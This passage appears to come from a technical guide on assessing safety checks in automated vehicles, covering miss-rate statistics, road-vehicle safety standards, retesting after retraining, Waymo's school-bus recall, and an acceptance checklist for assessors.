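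These crashes may be rare, since small random changes to the errors usually prevented the collision. Sadeghi and colleagues say that nobody can calculate the total probability of such errors in practice, so an assessor can't use the study to estimate how often a highly rated perception system will cause a crash. The study does show that a high rating doesn't prove the system won't cause one.

### The rate of false-safe verdicts

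A more useful measure is how often the check approves something dangerous. The invented attack test earlier gave this in two forms. The first was the share of approved plans that were dangerous, which is how often situations judged safe turn out to be unsafe. The second was the share of dangerous plans that the check approved. This is its miss rate, and it is better for planning tests. Multiplying the miss rate by the hourly rate of dangerous plans gives the risk per hour. In the risk calculation for a shared perception error, dangerous plans arose at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, so a check that missed 0.1% of them would approve one about every 9 million hours.

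Both calculations need four linked records for each encounter:

| Record | What to store | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Every value the check read, with its time and the software version | Whether the input was wrong |
| Verdict | Approval, refusal or change, and the margin | Whether the check applied its rule correctly |
| Action | The command that the vehicle carried out | Whether the vehicle obeyed the verdict |
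| Real outcome | The true positions, the closest approach and any broken traffic rule | Whether the approved plan was dangerous |

The real outcome has to come from a source other than the module under test. If the perception software also selects which encounters to log, a pedestrian it never detected won't be recorded, and the miss rate will look too low. Engineers can use separate sensors or have people label the recordings. They also need to count approved plans that ended well only because another driver braked. For plans the check refused, the outcome has to come from a replay in simulation.

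An assessor can't get such records from a public benchmark. In a July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues found that existing benchmarks for safe learning record the harm that occurred, but not what a safety check had predicted. They think today's simulators and datasets would be sufficient if researchers logged more, so it is reasonable to ask a developer for these records.

The records should also show why a verdict was wrong, because the fix depends on the cause. Liu and colleagues describe four things that can mislead a check that uses a world model: a false picture of the present, a wrong prediction of what the action will do, a wrong rule, or too much confidence in an uncertain prediction. A better camera, for example, can help with a false picture of the present but not with a wrong rule.

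### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a check faces *n* independent dangerous encounters and approves none of them. The 95% upper limit on its miss rate *p* is the value at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 encounters, the limit is about 0.1%. The table shows roughly how many encounters are needed to support a claim when the test produces a few false-safe verdicts.

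| False-safe verdicts in the test | To claim less than 1% | To claim less than 0.1% | To claim less than 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The developer has to fix the number of encounters in advance, because these figures don't apply if the team keeps testing until the result looks good. If the team changes the software after a failure, it has to start a new count.

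A check that meets the claimed limit can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. An assessor can therefore allow one or two misses in a larger test without being lenient, as long as the test plan set that allowance beforehand.

Dangerous encounters are also rare. At 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, a fleet would need to drive about 27 million hours to meet 3,000 of them. Most of the evidence must therefore come from simulation and closed courses, and its reliability depends on how closely those tests match real roads. The limit for a particular condition also depends on how many encounters took place in it. If only 300 of the 3,000 were at night, the limit for night driving is 1%.

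**Successive images of the same pedestrian tend to share their errors**, as explained earlier, so they should not be counted as independent encounters. At ten images a second, 60 five-second approaches produce 3,000 images but at most 60 independent encounters, so the upper limit is 4.9% instead of 0.1%. Simulations can have the same problem. If a developer runs 100 small variations of each of 30 road layouts, and the result depends mainly on the layout, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 independent encounters, for which the limit is 9.5%.

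**Random sampling does not account for attacks.** The calculation assumes that future encounters will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker looks for those that don't. Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted their system until it caused no collision with 100 random samples of typical perception errors in each scenario. Their directed search then found failures in every scenario. Even 100 fresh samples without a collision would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a failure too rare to appear in those samples can still be easy to find by directed search. An assessor should therefore keep the attack tests separate from the miss rate and judge them by what the attacker knew and could change.

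### What the standards require

Four standards guide these decisions for road vehicles. None sets a maximum miss rate for a safety check, so the developer has to propose and defend one.

| Standard | Main subject | Requirements that matter for the check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Analyse failures that could affect parts assumed to be independent. Confirm that the assumptions behind a separately developed component hold in this vehicle. |
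| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a sensor that can't detect an obstacle in certain light | Identify the conditions that expose such weaknesses, and compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Link safety requirements for the AI to its training data and tests. Monitor it in service, and approve any modified version again before release. |
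| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The whole automated vehicle | Write a safety case, which is an argument with stated assumptions and evidence for each claim. Measure in service whether the claims remain true. |

The ISO editions are those cited in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, February 2026).

Analyses under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can both miss a shared perception error. Suppose the planner's network and the check's network both fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. Neither network has a fault as ISO 26262 defines it, so an analysis of dependent failures that considers only faults will omit this case. An engineer working under ISO 21448 may list dark clothing as a weakness of each network without noticing that it can make both fail at once. The assessor should ask for one analysis of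 dependent failures that covers weather, training data, labels and maps as well as power supplies and processors.

### Harm from a part rated as not safety-relevant

Developers using ISO 26262 rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver can control it. Riskier hazards get a safety integrity level from A to D, and the rest are rated QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality processes are enough. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that developers too often take QM to mean that a component can't cause harm.

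Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. A perception module decides whether the car is on one. Suppose it mistakes a similar road beside a motorway for the motorway itself. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly calculated path out of its lane and into another vehicle.

The module acts as a gate here, and the error that matters is a "safe" output when the situation is unsafe. Abbaspour and colleagues rate the possible injuries as severe but probably survivable, the situation as uncommon and the car as normally controllable. Under ISO 26262, that combination gives a rating of QM (quality management), partly because the driver is responsible for supervising the car. ISO 21448 instead requires developers to assess the remaining risk, because severity and difficulty of control are both rated above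 zero.

Abbaspour and colleagues show that a QM rating doesn't rule out harm, but not how often such harm occurs, because they assume that the remaining risk in their example is too high. An assessor can still conclude from their argument that any component whose output a safety check trusts needs a safety analysis, whatever its rating.

Their proposed requirements also show how misleading an accuracy figure can be. The module must be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, the module makes at least 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow at least 1,800 errors.

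Under another requirement, the driver must take over when the module's confidence falls below 0.80, which doesn't help if the module reports high confidence in a wrong output. The requirement to combine satellite positioning, camera and radar gives better protection. Abbaspour and colleagues also mention a possible target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. Showing at 95% confidence that the target is met would take about 3 million kilometres without an event.

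### What to test again after retraining

Retraining a perception or prediction module changes its errors, so most of the evidence about the check describes a system that no longer exists. The engineer has to repeat at least this work:

1. Replay recorded encounters through the old and new modules and compare the check's verdicts. Every change from refusal to approval needs an explanation.
2. Recalculate error bounds, prediction regions and monitor thresholds, which engineers derived from the old module's errors.
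3. Run the new module, the planner and the check together in simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next.
4. Search for new attacks. An attack pattern made for the old network may fail on the new one while another succeeds.
5. Test every other feature that uses the module's output, including features that nobody has changed.
6. Start a new count of encounters for the miss rate.

Developers can test several versions on the same recorded encounters, provided they never train or adjust the software on them. Once engineers have fixed the failures found in a set of recordings, retesting on that set mostly shows that the fixes work on those recordings, so the next version also needs to be tested on some new ones.

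Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why step 5 is needed. A new prediction method interfered with an existing feature that keeps its cars out of the way of buses. The events that followed also show how hard it is to tell whether a fix has worked.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

According to Waymo, the first known event was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's own monitoring found this event. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such cases and identified the cause. A company committee approved a fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall report mentions "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests.

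According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said in December it believed the fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, despite Texas authorities' request that it do so.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one case in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

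Neither statement settles whether the fix worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public, and that a query is not a finding. The period after the fix may also have been much longer than the one before it, because the faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, about two months before the fix was complete. In a hypothetical case with 10 incidents in the 8 weeks before the fix and 15 in the 25 school weeks after it, most incidents would come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. The later incidents show that the fix did not end the violations, though some may have had another cause, such as the remote agent's wrong answer in January.

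Waymo's figure has weaknesses too, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness records the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. A longer period without citations is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the cars commit violations.

Miles driven don't solve the problem either, because a car can pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one, and on most miles it doesn't. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, received over about seven weeks, come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. That rate doesn't measure how often the cars failed when they met a stopped bus.

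For each software version, Waymo could usefully report how many times its vehicles met a stopped school bus and how many times they passed one illegally. If the fleet had 3,000 independent meetings after the fix and no illegal passes, Waymo could claim an illegal-pass rate below about 0.1%. That is roughly one meeting for each vehicle in the query, so a fleet of this size could probably collect enough meetings within a school year. The count should include every illegal pass, whatever its cause, because a fix can remove one cause and leave another.

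A company can also limit the risk while it investigates. When its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, Waymo (2026) restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it started installing a software update, but the problem returned later in the year. Restricting service protected people, but it did not show that the update worked. To show that, the company needs to decide before the release what it will count, how many encounters it needs and how many violations will make it withdraw the software.

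### The acceptance list

An assessor who finds a gap doesn't always have to reject the whole system. If there is good evidence for a check at speeds up to 40 km/h in clear weather, it can be acceptable within those limits, provided the vehicle can reliably detect when it is about to leave them. Any one of the grounds in the right-hand column is enough to refuse a claim that goes beyond those limits.

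| Evidence required | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|
| A list, taken from the running code, of every value the check trusts, its source and its other users | The planner and the check share a value, and nothing could contradict a dangerous error in time |
| The speeds, objects and weather for which the claim holds | The vehicle can't detect that it has left these conditions |
| A miss rate with its 95% upper limit, counted by encounter and judged against separate evidence of what happened | The developer offers only perception scores or frame counts, or the tested module selected the encounters |
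| A risk calculation that includes shared errors and tries several values for them | The developer multiplied failure rates without evidence of independence |
| Error bounds tested in the conditions of use | The bounds come from average error, or no safe action remains when the error reaches its limit |
| Attack tests by someone who knows how the check works, with random errors of the same size for comparison | The developer tested only random noise, or a feasible attack produces false-safe verdicts |
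| The rate of false alarms and their effect on traffic | The check intervenes so often that operators will want to weaken it or switch it off |
| The monitor's measured miss rate, and a fallback for each situation | The fallback needs the module that the monitor has just reported as unreliable |
| A plan for retesting each release, counting encounters in service and withdrawing a bad version | The developer can change a trusted module without testing the check again |
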